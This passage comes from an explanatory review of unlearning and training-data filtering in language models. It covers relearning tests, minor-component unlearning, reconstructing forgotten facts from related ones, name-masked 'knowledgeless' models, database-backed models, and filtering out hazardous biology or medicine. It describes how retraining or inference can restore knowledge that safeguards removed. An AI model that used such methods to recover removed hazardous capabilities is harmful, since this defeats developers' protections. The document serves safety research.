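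### How good is the evidence from T and V?

The method works only if T gives no clues about V, and T can give clues in unexpected ways. Feng and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on some of them. This significantly improved its score on the remaining questions, even though they were about different people. The questions must have shared some pattern that helped the model choose the right options.

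Deeb and Roger checked for this with the birthdays. A model that had never seen any of them scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. This is good evidence in the case of the birthdays, but Deeb and Roger didn't report the same check for the other sets of facts, which the original model had already learned.

The test format could also exaggerate the recovery. Deeb and Roger trained and tested on multiple-choice questions, and Feng and colleagues found that the result of a relearning test can depend on how researchers determine the model's choice. After further training, unlearned models' scores on WMDP-Bio tended to return to their old level when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. The models recovered less, especially after NPO, when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' text instead. Some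 of the recovery may therefore be in the ability to pick the right letter, though a model can't pick the right letter for an unguessable date without some trace of the date.

A low score on V doesn't prove removal either. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if each fact is hidden in a different place, because recovering one wouldn't help recover the rest. To try a difficult case, they taught a model some birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. The weights that had learned the birthdays were untouched, so the information must still have been there. The model's score on those birthdays fell to 35%, while it still scored 82% on others it was meant to keep. Training on T raised its score on the hidden birthdays to 83%, so the test can evidently find some facts that have been hidden selectively.

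### Newer methods

In 2026, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied the same kind of test to newer methods. They first looked at how unlearning changes activations. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions, called dominant components, and only slightly along many others, called minor components. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant ones, and these were also the ones that retraining restored. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of a change that T steps of retraining undo is about

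1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where σ² is how much the activations vary along that direction and c is a constant. (Here T is a number of steps, not the set of facts.) If retraining undoes 95% of the change in one direction, it undoes only about 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Xiao and colleagues' method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant components before calculating the forget loss, so that unlearning has to change the minor ones. An earlier method, CIR, instead removes dominant components from the weight updates, and the two methods work best together. The table gives results for historical dates in Llama 3.1 8B. "Feed-forward breaking" applies a loss like that of circuit breaking to the outputs of feed-forward layers.

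| Method | Dates after unlearning | Dates after training on T | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4% | not given | 65.1% |
| RMU | 33.0% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| RMU with CIR | 30.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 31.7% | 33.7% | 57.2% |
| Feed-forward breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

RMU alone failed much as it had two years earlier. With both additions, the model regained only two percentage points. On WMDP-Bio, the best combination rose from 22.8% to 26.4% after retraining, while the original model scored 64.0%. These results also make it less likely that T contained the answers to V. If it did, these models should have learned them too, unless the new methods had also made learning harder.

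This is the best evidence here that unlearning can remove facts learned in pretraining, or at least make them very hard to recover. The new methods could still hide facts in a way that this retraining doesn't undo. Xiao and colleagues tested mainly for relearning, and they warn developers not to treat success on such tests as a guarantee of safety.

The difference between dominant and minor components may matter for reading too. Xiao and colleagues describe the dominant components as carrying what many texts have in common and the minor ones as carrying details of particular texts. Similarly, Merullo and colleagues found that memorised passages relied on patterns that other text rarely used. If this is right, older unlearning methods mostly disturb what a model needs for any text on the subject and leave much of the detail in place, which would be nearly the opposite of losing the facts and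 keeping the ability to read. But Xiao and colleagues didn't give their models passages to read, so we don't know whether MCU does better on this point.

### Working out a missing fact

Even if a model has lost a fact completely, it may be able to infer that fact from others. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. It may still retain the facts that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters.

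The researchers used five methods to make two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, unlearn 200 facts each. They then took candidate related facts from a public database and asked the model whether each was true, with "yes", "no" and "unknown" as options. They kept those it answered "yes" to with reasonable confidence, and followed chains of up to three facts from the subject of the forgotten fact to its object. They then asked a stronger model, GPT-o4-mini, to rate from 0 to 5 how well the remaining facts supported the forgotten one. Its ratings agreed closely with those of three PhD students on a sample of 50.

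Forgetting was measured as the share of this rating that a model lost after unlearning. Counting related facts reduced the measured forgetting by at least 20% in most cases, and by over 30% in more than half. For one version of NPO on Llama, the measured forgetting fell from 0.18 to 0.01. Models that kept most of their other knowledge about the same people and places also tended to keep the facts that supported the forgotten one.

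Some of these inferences are closer to guesses. One model seemed to have lost the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but it retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred that B+H had created the building, which is plausible, but an architect can work for a company without designing everything it owns. Because the judge did the reasoning, the experiment shows that someone could piece together a missing fact by questioning an unlearned model, but not that the model would work it out unaided.

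### Cutting the paths

In a Harry Potter example from *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026), a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it knows that they have the same parents. Deleting every related fact would prevent this, but the model would lose far more than the developer intended. Wang, Niu and colleagues therefore try to delete as few related facts as possible.

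Their method, DUMIC, searches for chains of facts that support the target, checks that each chain really does so, and then chooses which facts to delete. It has to break every chain at least once while keeping the total cost as low as possible, which mathematicians call a minimum cut. The cost of deleting a fact is the model's confidence in it. Suppose the confidences are:

| Fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
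| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.9 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.7 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.9 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.6 |

One chain runs through Arthur and the other through Molly. Deleting all four facts carries a penalty of 3.1. The lowest penalty is 1.3, for deleting only the two facts about Ginny. The model then loses the information about who Ginny's parents are, although nobody asked for its removal.

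Wang and colleagues tested this in two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using 100 facts from the books for each. The forgetting score measures how far unlearning weakened the supporting chains, up to a maximum of 1. The other score is the share of questions about nearby facts that the model answered the same way as before. These results are for NPO with a retain loss.

| What they deleted | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: nearby facts | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: nearby facts |
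|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target facts | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| All supporting facts too | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| The minimum cut | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.84 |

The cut achieved most of the forgetting on Qwen with much less damage, but it left many chains intact on Gemma. Deleting all the supporting facts from Gemma with plain gradient ascent gave a perfect forgetting score, but the model's scores for nearby facts and for reasoning both fell to zero. Its MMLU score fell only from 76% to 74%, so a test of general knowledge alone would have missed the damage.

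The search also misses chains. On Gemma it found 1,376 valid chains, while a search through a reference list of facts from the books found 2,794. The method gets worse with more facts to forget. On Qwen, the average forgetting score was 0.99 for 50 facts, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may cover the additional facts less well. Removing a whole subject would involve far more than 200 facts.

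### Is a fact that can be derived still known?

By Deeb and Roger's definition, a fact hasn't gone if it follows from others in the model. For example, if the model still knows that Ron and Ginny have the same parents, its weights would have been different had they not been siblings. Everyday usage is less strict about what counts as losing a fact, and how much work the derivation takes seems to matter. Someone who knows that a bag holds twelve apples also knows that it holds more than three, even if they've never thought about it, but someone who knows the axioms of arithmetic doesn't know every theorem. A model that can reason at length before answering can derive more.

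In practice, it usually doesn't matter how the model arrives at the fact. A person who wants a model to forget their address gains little if it can still work out the address from their employer and commute. A test should therefore give the model time to reason and include questions about related facts.

To stop a model from deriving a fact, one has to delete either some of the facts it would use or its ability to reason from them. Deleting the reasoning would be much more damaging. Inferring "siblings" from "same parents" is part of understanding the word "sibling", so a model that couldn't do it would misunderstand text about brothers and sisters. Deleting the facts is better, but it also removes some knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

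Suppose a developer wants to remove from a model the fact that fluconazole raises the level of warfarin in the blood. The model can derive this from two other facts: CYP2C9 breaks warfarin down, and fluconazole blocks CYP2C9. Deleting either one blocks this derivation. The first is a fact about warfarin, which the developer may have meant to remove anyway. The second is about another drug, and doctors need it for other medicines that CYP2C9 breaks down. A minimum cut based on confidence would delete whichever fact had the lower confidence, even if it was the more useful one.

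## Can a model read about people and places it never learned about?

Small language models can read about named people and places without having learned much about them in training. Researchers have built such models by hiding names in the training text, and these models did slightly better than ordinary ones on questions that came with a supporting passage. However, they kept their general knowledge of the world, and hiding names in the test questions may have made them seem more ignorant and better at reading than they were.

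### Hiding the names

For *Knowledgeless Language Models*, researchers trained models from scratch on text without names. A program called a tagger finds the names of people, places, organisations, products, events, nationalities, languages and so on. It replaces each one with a placeholder that gives its type and a number:

- Before: "Leonardo DiCaprio was born in Los Angeles, California."
- After: "PERSON442 was born in GPE861."

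"GPE" stands for geopolitical entity, which covers countries, states and cities. Within a document, the same placeholder replaces each mention of a name, so the model can still follow who did what. PERSON442 may stand for someone else in another document, which stops the model from learning facts about one person.

Each knowledgeless model had a standard twin that trained on the same text with the names left in. In the longest training run, both models had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 20 billion tokens. The tests included LAMA, in which a model fills in the missing fact in a short statement, and SQuAD, in which it answers questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia.

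| Test | Standard model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, closed-book | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| LAMA, open-book | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| SQuAD, closed-book | 27.5% | 1.9% |
| SQuAD, open-book | 49.8% | 56.7% |

The knowledgeless model answered almost no questions from memory, but when both models were given a passage, it scored about seven points higher than its standard twin. On LAMA, the passage raised the knowledgeless model's score by 41.9 points and the standard model's by only 5.1. The knowledgeless models also scored higher with a passage at all the other sizes, from 135 million to three billion weights.

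To check general language ability, the researchers ran SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, on a different pair of twin models with about a billion weights each. The standard model averaged 64.4% and the knowledgeless one 65.8%. The knowledgeless model did better at telling whether one sentence follows from another (66.5% against 62.8%) and at working out what a pronoun refers to (63.7% against 61.4%). It did worse at telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (58.8% against 61.2%). Differences this small could be chance, but the results show no sign that hiding names broadly damaged the model's ability to understand language.

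### Did the model really lack the facts?

The closed-book scores may exaggerate how little the model knows. According to the paper, the tagger also masks the names in test questions, and a program restores them in the answers. "Where was Leonardo DiCaprio born?" would become "Where was PERSON442 born?" Nobody could answer that without a passage, however much they knew about DiCaprio, so a fair closed-book test would use his real name.

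The appendix has some evidence on this, but it is hard to interpret. In one table, a knowledgeless model has the same closed-book average, 2.9%, with masked questions and with real names. It is unclear whether the researchers repeated the closed-book questions in the second test, because their description of it covers only open-book ones. If they did, the result would answer the objection.

Another result in the table suggests that at least some closed-book questions did contain real names. The researchers trained a standard model further on masked text, and its closed-book average fell only from 34.1% to 28.5%. It is unlikely to have scored that high without seeing whom the questions were about. If the knowledgeless model answered the same questions, its low score does reflect missing facts. The result also suggests that hiding names in further training has little effect on a model that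 has already learned them.

The researchers then varied the share of names they masked in training, and the closed-book average was 20.9% with half the names masked and 9.0% with three-quarters masked. Masking the same shares of names in the test questions would by itself cut a score of 34.1% to about 17% and 9%, so the lower averages may not reflect a steady loss of knowledge.

The model's training is a better reason to think it lacks the facts. It can't learn where DiCaprio comes from if it only ever reads about PERSON442 and GPE861. Some facts will get through, because the tagger misses an estimated 10 to 13% of names. The researchers expect the missed names to be mostly rare. A description such as "the 44th President" can also identify someone without a name.

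The researchers also trained a probe to identify which person or thing a text was about, using a model's activations. It was right 52.1% of the time for the knowledgeless model and 78.4% for the standard one. The paper doesn't report the accuracy expected from guessing, so these results show a reduction but not how much information is left.

### Why did it read better?

The researchers think that a model with few stored facts relies more on the passage in front of it. The standard model's small gain from the passages on LAMA fits this explanation. But the placeholders also make the questions easier, because they show which words are names and what kind of thing each one names. If a passage mentions only one place, a model can work out where PERSON442 was born by finding the only GPE placeholder. The models could have learned such shortcuts because the researchers fine-tuned each one on every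 benchmark's training questions before testing it.

A comparison in the appendix suggests that the placeholders matter. The researchers replaced names with random names of the same type instead of masking them, so a sentence about DiCaprio might name some other person. This should also prevent a model from learning true facts about DiCaprio. If the knowledgeless model read better mainly because it lacked facts, the model trained with random names should have improved about as much. On questions accompanied by passages from a Wikipedia search, it scored 38.1%, compared with 35.7% for the standard model and 44.9% for the knowledgeless one. However, the random names may have harmed the model by teaching it false facts or making documents hard to follow.

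The best evidence that a knowledgeless model can read about real people comes from FEVER, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if evidence supports a claim. A knowledgeless model scored 93.8 with masked names and 89.6 with real ones, so the placeholders had probably helped a little. The lower score was still higher than that of any standard model in the study, even though most of the names must have been new to the knowledgeless model. On four other benchmarks, using real names changed the scores by less than two points. Two of those test everyday common sense and contain few names, so they provide little evidence about reading unfamiliar ones.

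One of the paper's examples from FEVER shows how masking can remove the information needed to check a claim. The claim was that the actor who played Jack in *Titanic* was born in Los Angeles. The tagger masked the city but missed "Jack" and "Titanic". It masked the character's full name in the evidence, which became a statement that PERSON442 had played PERSON286 and came from GPE861. Nothing in the evidence, at least as the paper prints it, shows that PERSON286 is Jack. The knowledgeless model labelled the claim "true", which was correct but must have been partly a guess. Its standard counterpart, which was given all the names, labelled the claim as not having enough information.

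### Looking facts up instead of storing them

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, left the names in the training text and tried to keep the facts out of the weights. Before training, another language model adds database queries to the text, so that a sentence about Napoleon becomes:

Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

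The new model learns to write the part of the query before the arrow. When someone uses the model, a program searches a database of 54.6 million facts, inserts the answer after the arrow, and lets the model carry on writing. Training uses the loss

−Σ m_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where m_t is 0 for the tokens of the looked-up value and 1 for almost all others. The model therefore pays no penalty for failing to predict the date inside the brackets. It does have to predict the date that follows, but it can copy that from a few words earlier. Copying already makes the penalty small, so the model has little to gain from storing the date.

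This design avoids the problem with masked questions because the researchers can ask about Napoleon by name and switch off the database to see what the weights contain. They tested models with 124 million to 382 million weights, each paired with a standard model. The table gives results for the largest pair.

| Test | Standard model | With the database | Without the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing factual statements | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |
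| Accuracy of facts in biographies | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |

Without its database, the limited-memory model still scored about three-quarters as high as its twin on factual statements. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights. Some of the correct answers may be guesses. In one item, the model has to give the next word after "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", and it could guess "actor" without having learned anything about him. The test also counts an answer as correct if the right word is among the first five the model writes. But the test could also understate how much the model has stored, because a model that has learned to look facts up may not produce its stored facts when the database is off.

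An earlier version of the paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), gives detailed results on language understanding. Across five tests, the largest limited-memory model averaged 37.8% and its standard twin 37.7%. The twins were also within a point of each other at the other three sizes. But all these models scored only slightly above the 30.7% expected from guessing, so the tests can't reveal much damage to understanding.

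These tests are also mostly about common sense, and none requires a model to read a passage about a person it doesn't know. The database requires a little reading, because the model has to use the value it gets back, but copying a date into the next few words is about the easiest open-book test possible.

The design makes it easy to remove facts about one person. Zhao and colleagues put the facts about TOFU's invented authors in the database, then deleted the entries for 5% of the data. Afterwards, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that had never trained on that 5%. Its other abilities didn't suffer, because its weights hadn't changed. However, deleting an entry removes a fact only if training kept that fact out of the weights. The scores without the database suggest that training often fails to do this for facts from Wikipedia.

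*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to facts that don't fit the pattern of a thing, a relation and a value. The method marks any short stretch of text that answers a factual question and leaves it out of the training loss. The model searches the database with its own activations instead of writing a query. This works on general web pages as well as Wikipedia, and the largest database has about 2.2 billion entries. One model with only 360 million weights did about as well as GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, on a test of short factual questions. Scores on language-understanding tests stayed about the same.

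### How much text has to go?

Both designs depend on finding the facts in the training text. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) measured how much text must be removed to keep a model from seeing a fact. They wanted to know whether a model that learns a fact in English can use it in Persian, so they needed Persian text that didn't teach the same fact.

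Researchers took a model of 572 million weights that had trained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They chose 500 facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, and made several versions of the Persian text. They then tested each model by having it choose, in Persian, between the right answer and four similar wrong ones. For Einstein's place of death, the wrong answers would be other places he might plausibly have died.

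| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Correct in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| No Persian at all | – | 26.0% |
| Full text | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that mention both Einstein and Princeton | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that mentions Einstein | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| With neutral sentences in place of those about Einstein | 8.09% | 28.0% |
| Without some random sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% |

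(Einstein and Princeton stand for all 500 facts here.)

Removing the sentences that state a fact did not always stop the model from getting it right. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model picked up facts from the wider context. For example, a document might say in one sentence that Einstein moved to Princeton and in another that he died there, calling him only "he". The model might instead have known the facts from English, so they looked at those it got wrong in English. It got 30.1% of these right in Persian. After they removed every sentence that mentioned the subject, that figure fell to 24.4%, about the same as for the model that had seen no Persian.

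So a fact counted as unseen only after every sentence with the person's name was removed. Removing almost as much text at random made no real difference, so the drop in accuracy didn't come from losing 8.5% of the text. This suggests that the names the tagger missed in *Knowledgeless Language Models* could matter more than you'd expect from their number. If the tagger misses DiCaprio's name once in an article, the sentences around it may still teach the model something about him.

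Even with every Persian mention gone, the model could sometimes use what it had learned in English. Of the facts it knew in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian, compared with 27.5% for the model with no Persian. This depended on how often the English text mentioned the person or thing, and hardly anything carried over below 1,000 mentions. Facts about Persian subjects therefore carried over less often (25.0%) than facts about subjects known around the world (41.5%). Someone removing a famous person from training text would have to filter every language in it.

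Neutral mentions of a name seemed to lower the model's accuracy, which fell from 32.4% to 28.0%. Oji and colleagues wrote 100 bland sentences for each type of subject, which were true of every subject of that type and gave no hint of the facts in the test. The drop is surprising because the sentences could have helped the model recognize the Persian spelling of "Einstein" and connect it to what it had learned in English.

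They offer two explanations. After many sentences that could be about anyone, the model may come to treat the Persian name as little more than a word that appears in bland sentences, which could weaken the name's link to what the model learned in English. Or the repetition itself may have caused the harm, since the same 100 sentences were repeated many times, and repeated text is known to make models worse.

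There may also be little to explain. When Oji and colleagues phrased the test items as questions instead of statements, the model that had seen the neutral sentences scored 2.9 points higher than the one that had never seen the names. So neutral mentions may affect how a model responds to one type of test without much changing its knowledge of the fact.

The study tested only recall. A good open-book test would be to give a Persian passage about Einstein to a model whose training text mentioned him only in another language.

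### Names and general knowledge

Hiding names removes only one kind of knowledge. In their 2025 version, Zhao and colleagues divide the knowledge in a sentence about Napoleon's birth into specific knowledge (the date, the town and his mother's name) and common knowledge (that his mother gave birth to him at some place and time). They want to keep common knowledge in the model's weights and move specific knowledge out, because common knowledge helps with sentences about anyone, while the date helps with very few.

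A knowledgeless model also keeps common knowledge. The tagger doesn't tag dates, numbers or amounts of money, and it isn't meant to tag common nouns. The model can still learn that actors appear in films, that companies have chief executives and that iron sinks. In the run with 20 billion tokens, it scored 80.7% on a test of everyday physical knowledge, compared with 75.0% for its standard twin.

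This helps explain why the model could read so well. A baseball fan who has never heard of the Milwaukee Brewers can still follow a report of one of their games, because the fan knows the rules. Using a name also requires little knowledge. In Kripke's examples, people who know almost nothing about Feynman can still use his name to refer to him.

Some sentences are exceptions because they rely on facts the text doesn't give. To fully understand "After Chernobyl, they stopped giving the children fresh milk", a reader has to know about the nuclear accident there. With the name masked, a model could work out that something had made milk unsafe, but not that it was a nuclear accident. Tests such as SQuAD rarely require this kind of knowledge, because the answer is in the passage.

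The tagger also doesn't separate names from other words cleanly. It masks nationalities and languages, so a knowledgeless model has few chances to learn what "Danish" means, although most people would count that as knowing a word. It also mistakenly replaced "microwave" with PRODUCT195 in a test question that asked whether a microwave would heat a brick faster than a glass of water. The model correctly answered "no", with 61% confidence, but it can't have reasoned from how microwaves work if it didn't know the question was about one.

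The tagger should treat generic drug names such as "warfarin" and "fluconazole" as common nouns, so a knowledgeless model could still learn what both drugs do and why doctors avoid combining them. It would not know who discovered them or which companies sell them. It could read an article about warfarin partly because it had kept the facts that matter most for understanding it.

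## Can a model read about a science it was never taught?

A model that has seen almost no text about a branch of biology can still answer questions about it from a passage that contains the answers. O'Brien and colleagues found this with models they trained from scratch on filtered text. Not knowing a science should make reading harder than not knowing names. Someone who has never heard of Leonardo DiCaprio can still understand that he was born in Los Angeles, but someone who doesn't know what an enzyme is will struggle with most of an article about one.

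### Leaving out the documents

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to make models that anyone could download but that contained little knowledge of hazardous biology. They used another language model to pick out 6,178 technical terms from papers on the subject. Their strong filter removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version used a second program to check the flagged documents in the final stage, which reduced the share removed from that stage to 4.96%. All the models had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens.

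The list was deliberately broad. In a trial on labelled documents, it flagged 98% of the documents on the hazardous subject, but roughly half of everything it flagged was about something else. It included ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", so filtering also removed a good deal of harmless biology from the models' training data.

| Closed-book and general tests | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
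|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, 868 repaired questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP-Bio, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU exam questions | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Last word of a passage | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They did better when the options were shown, perhaps because some wrong answers can be ruled out without knowing the subject. The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge of the subject, so filtering could lower the score on the harder version by only about 11 points.

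A filtered model might also do badly because it has had less practice with multiple-choice biology questions. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on nearly 100,000 documents of multiple-choice questions, leaving out any that the term list flagged. Both improved by about two points and the gap stayed the same, so the filtered model probably lacked facts rather than practice.

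On the last-word test, which is partly a test of reading, the filtered models did at least as well as the unfiltered one. The seven-point gain for the weak filter probably means little, because the unfiltered model's score on this test is 51.9% elsewhere in the paper. But the results show no sign that leaving out a twelfth of the documents made the models worse at reading in general. This is consistent with a model learning to read from nearly all its training text and learning the facts of a specialised subject from a small part of it.

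### Answering from an abstract

For their open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from papers on the hazardous subject. They then tested their models with and without the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well.

The researchers then applied circuit breaking to the filtered models, which made them worse at answering even when they were given the abstract. The models with and without circuit breaking had trained on the same filtered text and lacked the same facts, so missing facts can't explain the difference. The damage must have come from circuit breaking, much as RMU stopped models from reading about TOFU's invented authors. Further training on the hazardous papers undid this damage too, and afterward none of the protected models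 reliably failed the open-book test.

It is less clear how much understanding the test required. The researchers describe the questions as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, but they instructed Claude to write challenging, PhD-level questions that would take "a deep understanding" and solid background knowledge to answer. The two descriptions can't both be right for the same question. If the first is accurate, a model could often answer correctly by picking the option that best matched the abstract's wording.

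That would be no harder than the easier warfarin question, which a model can answer by copying. The abstracts were also real, so the unfiltered model could have answered some questions from memory. Altering the abstracts would have shown which ones.

The filter may have left the models with much of what they needed to understand text about the subject. It kept documents with only one term from the list, so the training text probably still contained many of the technical words, though rarely in articles about the subject. It also contained a good deal of other science. Students have trouble understanding a text about ecology when their knowledge is below a certain threshold, and the models may have been above a similar one.

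Another experiment suggests that familiarity with a subject's vocabulary can raise test scores without any true facts. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers to make them false, then mixed the results into the final stage of training. In one version, each paper kept its main subject but the rest became a jumble of high-school cell biology. The researchers expected this to reduce the models' knowledge further, but it often raised their scores on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the biology-sounding text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. If so, some of an open-book score might also come from recognising which option sounds right.

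Developers may not always want to prevent this kind of reading. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running a filtered model on its own computers could give only approved scientists access to a database of the missing documents. This works only because the model can still use what it reads. They also point out that a model with a search tool may give little extra help to someone who could search for the same documents themselves.

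### Leaving out the words

Removing whole documents is a crude way to remove a subject, because a gardening article may contain one sentence about a disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medicine from training text token by token, while trying to keep biology. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology and disease as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy.

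About 77% of the documents in the training text contained at least one medical token. A program that judged whole documents marked 18% of them as medical, but only half of the tokens in those were medical. Filtering by document therefore removes a lot of harmless text and still lets many medical sentences through. Stray sentences can matter, since GPT-2 learned some basic French from scraps quoted in English web pages.

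To label the tokens, Rathi and Radford found 600 patterns of activity in another language model that respond to medical content. They used these patterns to label a sample of text, then trained a small classifier on the sample to label the rest. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" may be a medical word in one article and a computing word in another.

They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and hid the medical tokens in two ways. One example is "warfarin" in the sentence "She took her warfarin before lunch and went back to work." In loss masking, the model gets the whole sentence as input but isn't trained to predict "warfarin", just as Zhao and colleagues didn't train their models to predict looked-up facts. Because "warfarin" is still in the input when the model learns to predict "before lunch", the model can learn that people take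 warfarin around mealtimes. Token removal also replaces the word in the input with a placeholder, so the model gets only "She took her [placeholder] before lunch and went back to work."

Loss masking therefore trains a model to read about medicine but not to write about it. Token removal trains it to do neither, except on the medical words that the classifier misses.

### How much medicine was lost?

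Rathi and Radford measured the loss of medicine by the

compute slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model / computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computing. Shilov and colleagues found a similar effect from document filtering when they left biology articles out of a smaller model's training, which was equivalent to 95% less training, or a slowdown of 20. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

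The model probably understood more than the figure of 7,000 suggests. The researchers had removed non-medical tokens from the test articles, so the score depends mainly on how well a model predicts medical words. A model that has rarely been trained to produce "warfarin" will tend to give the word a low probability even when the previous sentence makes it the obvious choice. Similarly, a person who can follow a lecture in a foreign language may be bad at finishing the lecturer's sentences. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this measure favours loss masking, and they also tested their largest models on questions.

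All the filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States. Token filtering lowered scores somewhat more than document filtering did on the American questions and on the medical parts of MMLU. The models' biology scores fell slightly, and their scores on other sciences and the humanities didn't noticeably change. Filtering therefore did much less damage to biology, a neighbouring subject, than RMU did to jurisprudence when researchers used it to remove law.

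The boundary depends on accurate labels, however. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some tokens, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about a tenth as effective as filtering from the start.

### A cold is a lack of heat

The filtered models' answers to ordinary health questions suggest that token filtering removed some word meanings along with the facts. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to chat, asked them questions that people often type into search engines, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. After token filtering, the answers were about ten times less likely to be correct and four times less likely to be relevant or coherent, according to the paper's main text. A figure caption instead gives up to 20 times for correctness and three times for the other two. Document filtering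 did less harm on all three measures.

The judge was told to count an answer as coherent if it read as fluent English, even if it didn't make sense. Many of these answers therefore failed as English, not just as medicine. Some were circular, such as one that listed a red eye among the causes of a red eye, and another repeated the word "bacteria" over and over. Yet the same models responded to everyday requests about as fluently as the unfiltered one. They evidently still had their grammar, but it did little to keep their answers fluent once they ran out of relevant content.

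One question was how to tell a cold from Covid. The answer from the model trained with token removal defined a cold as "a lack of heat", usually below 10°C. The answer from the one trained with loss masking was also about temperatures. The document-filtered model's answer began the same way but later included coughing, sneezing and congestion. Most people would say that any English speaker knows what having a cold means, even one who knows little medicine. The filter seems to have removed that meaning of a common word and left the other.

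The model trained with token removal made a similar mistake when asked whether an eye disease caused by diabetes can be corrected. It started to discuss therapy, which it advised approaching with empathy and without trying to fix the problem. It had probably learned the word "therapy" mostly from text about psychotherapy, which the filter left in because psychiatry didn't count as medicine.

The models also gave different answers when asked how doctors treat an arterial thrombus, which is a blood clot in an artery. The document-filtered model suggested anticoagulants and blood thinners, but also physical therapy. The model trained with loss masking described a thrombus as an infection. The term had appeared in its training text, but the model had learned little about its meaning, or at least couldn't explain it.

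These are single answers to a handful of questions, and models this size make plenty of mistakes even without filtering. Rathi and Radford also didn't give the models a medical passage and ask about its content, so the answers show what the models knew, not how well they could read. They did notice that the filtered models repeated medical words from the prompt but almost always misused them, which isn't encouraging.

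A passage could explain "thrombus" to such a model in half a sentence, as a clot that forms inside a blood vessel. But the filter would often have removed "clot" and "blood vessel" too, so the passage might have to explain them.

### Comparing the two filters

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hazardous biology | Medicine |
| Text removed | Documents with two or more listed terms | Medical words and phrases |
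| Largest model | 6.9 billion weights | 1.8 billion weights |
| Closed-book result | At or somewhat above guessing | Close to guessing |
| Other tests | Questions with an abstract | Predicting medical text, free answers |

Together, these results do not show that a model can know almost nothing about a science and still understand text about it. The models that did well with a passage had missed a specialised part of biology, and probably still knew many of its words. The models that had lost the words of a whole science were never given an open-book test. They were also smaller, and a small model may be poor at using a passage on any subject.

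Both studies used document filtering, and their results fit the idea that it leaves a subject's vocabulary partly intact. In the medical experiment, the document-filtered model gave more fluent and more accurate answers than the token-filtered models, and it would probably also understand medical text better. Someone who wanted to remove facts about medicine but keep the ability to read about it might therefore prefer document filtering, even though it is cruder, or use loss masking, which at least keeps the words in the model's training input.

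### Is recognising a subject the same as understanding it?

The filtered models could still recognise medical text. Rathi and Radford trained a probe on each model's activations to tell medical tokens from other tokens. The probes were slightly less accurate for the filtered models than for the unfiltered one, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

They then tried a finer distinction, between tokens from neurology papers and tokens from infectious disease papers. The probe did much worse on the models trained with token filtering than on the unfiltered model or the document-filtered one. They ran this test only on their smallest models, with 61 million weights, so larger ones might do better.

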